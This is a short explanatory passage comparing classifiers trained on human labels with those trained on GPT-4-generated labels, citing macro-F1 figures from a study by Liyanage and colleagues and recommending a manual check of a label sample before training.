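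A language model can supply training labels if there are no human ones, but classifiers trained on them are somewhat less accurate. Liyanage and colleagues trained their 26 models on human labels and then on GPT-4's. The average macro-F1 was 0.68 with human labels, 0.65 with GPT-4 labels from a prompt that included examples, and 0.57 with GPT-4 labels from a prompt without examples. The best embedding classifier dropped more, from 0.88 to 0.77 and 0.58, so it is worth checking a sample of the labels by hand before training on them.
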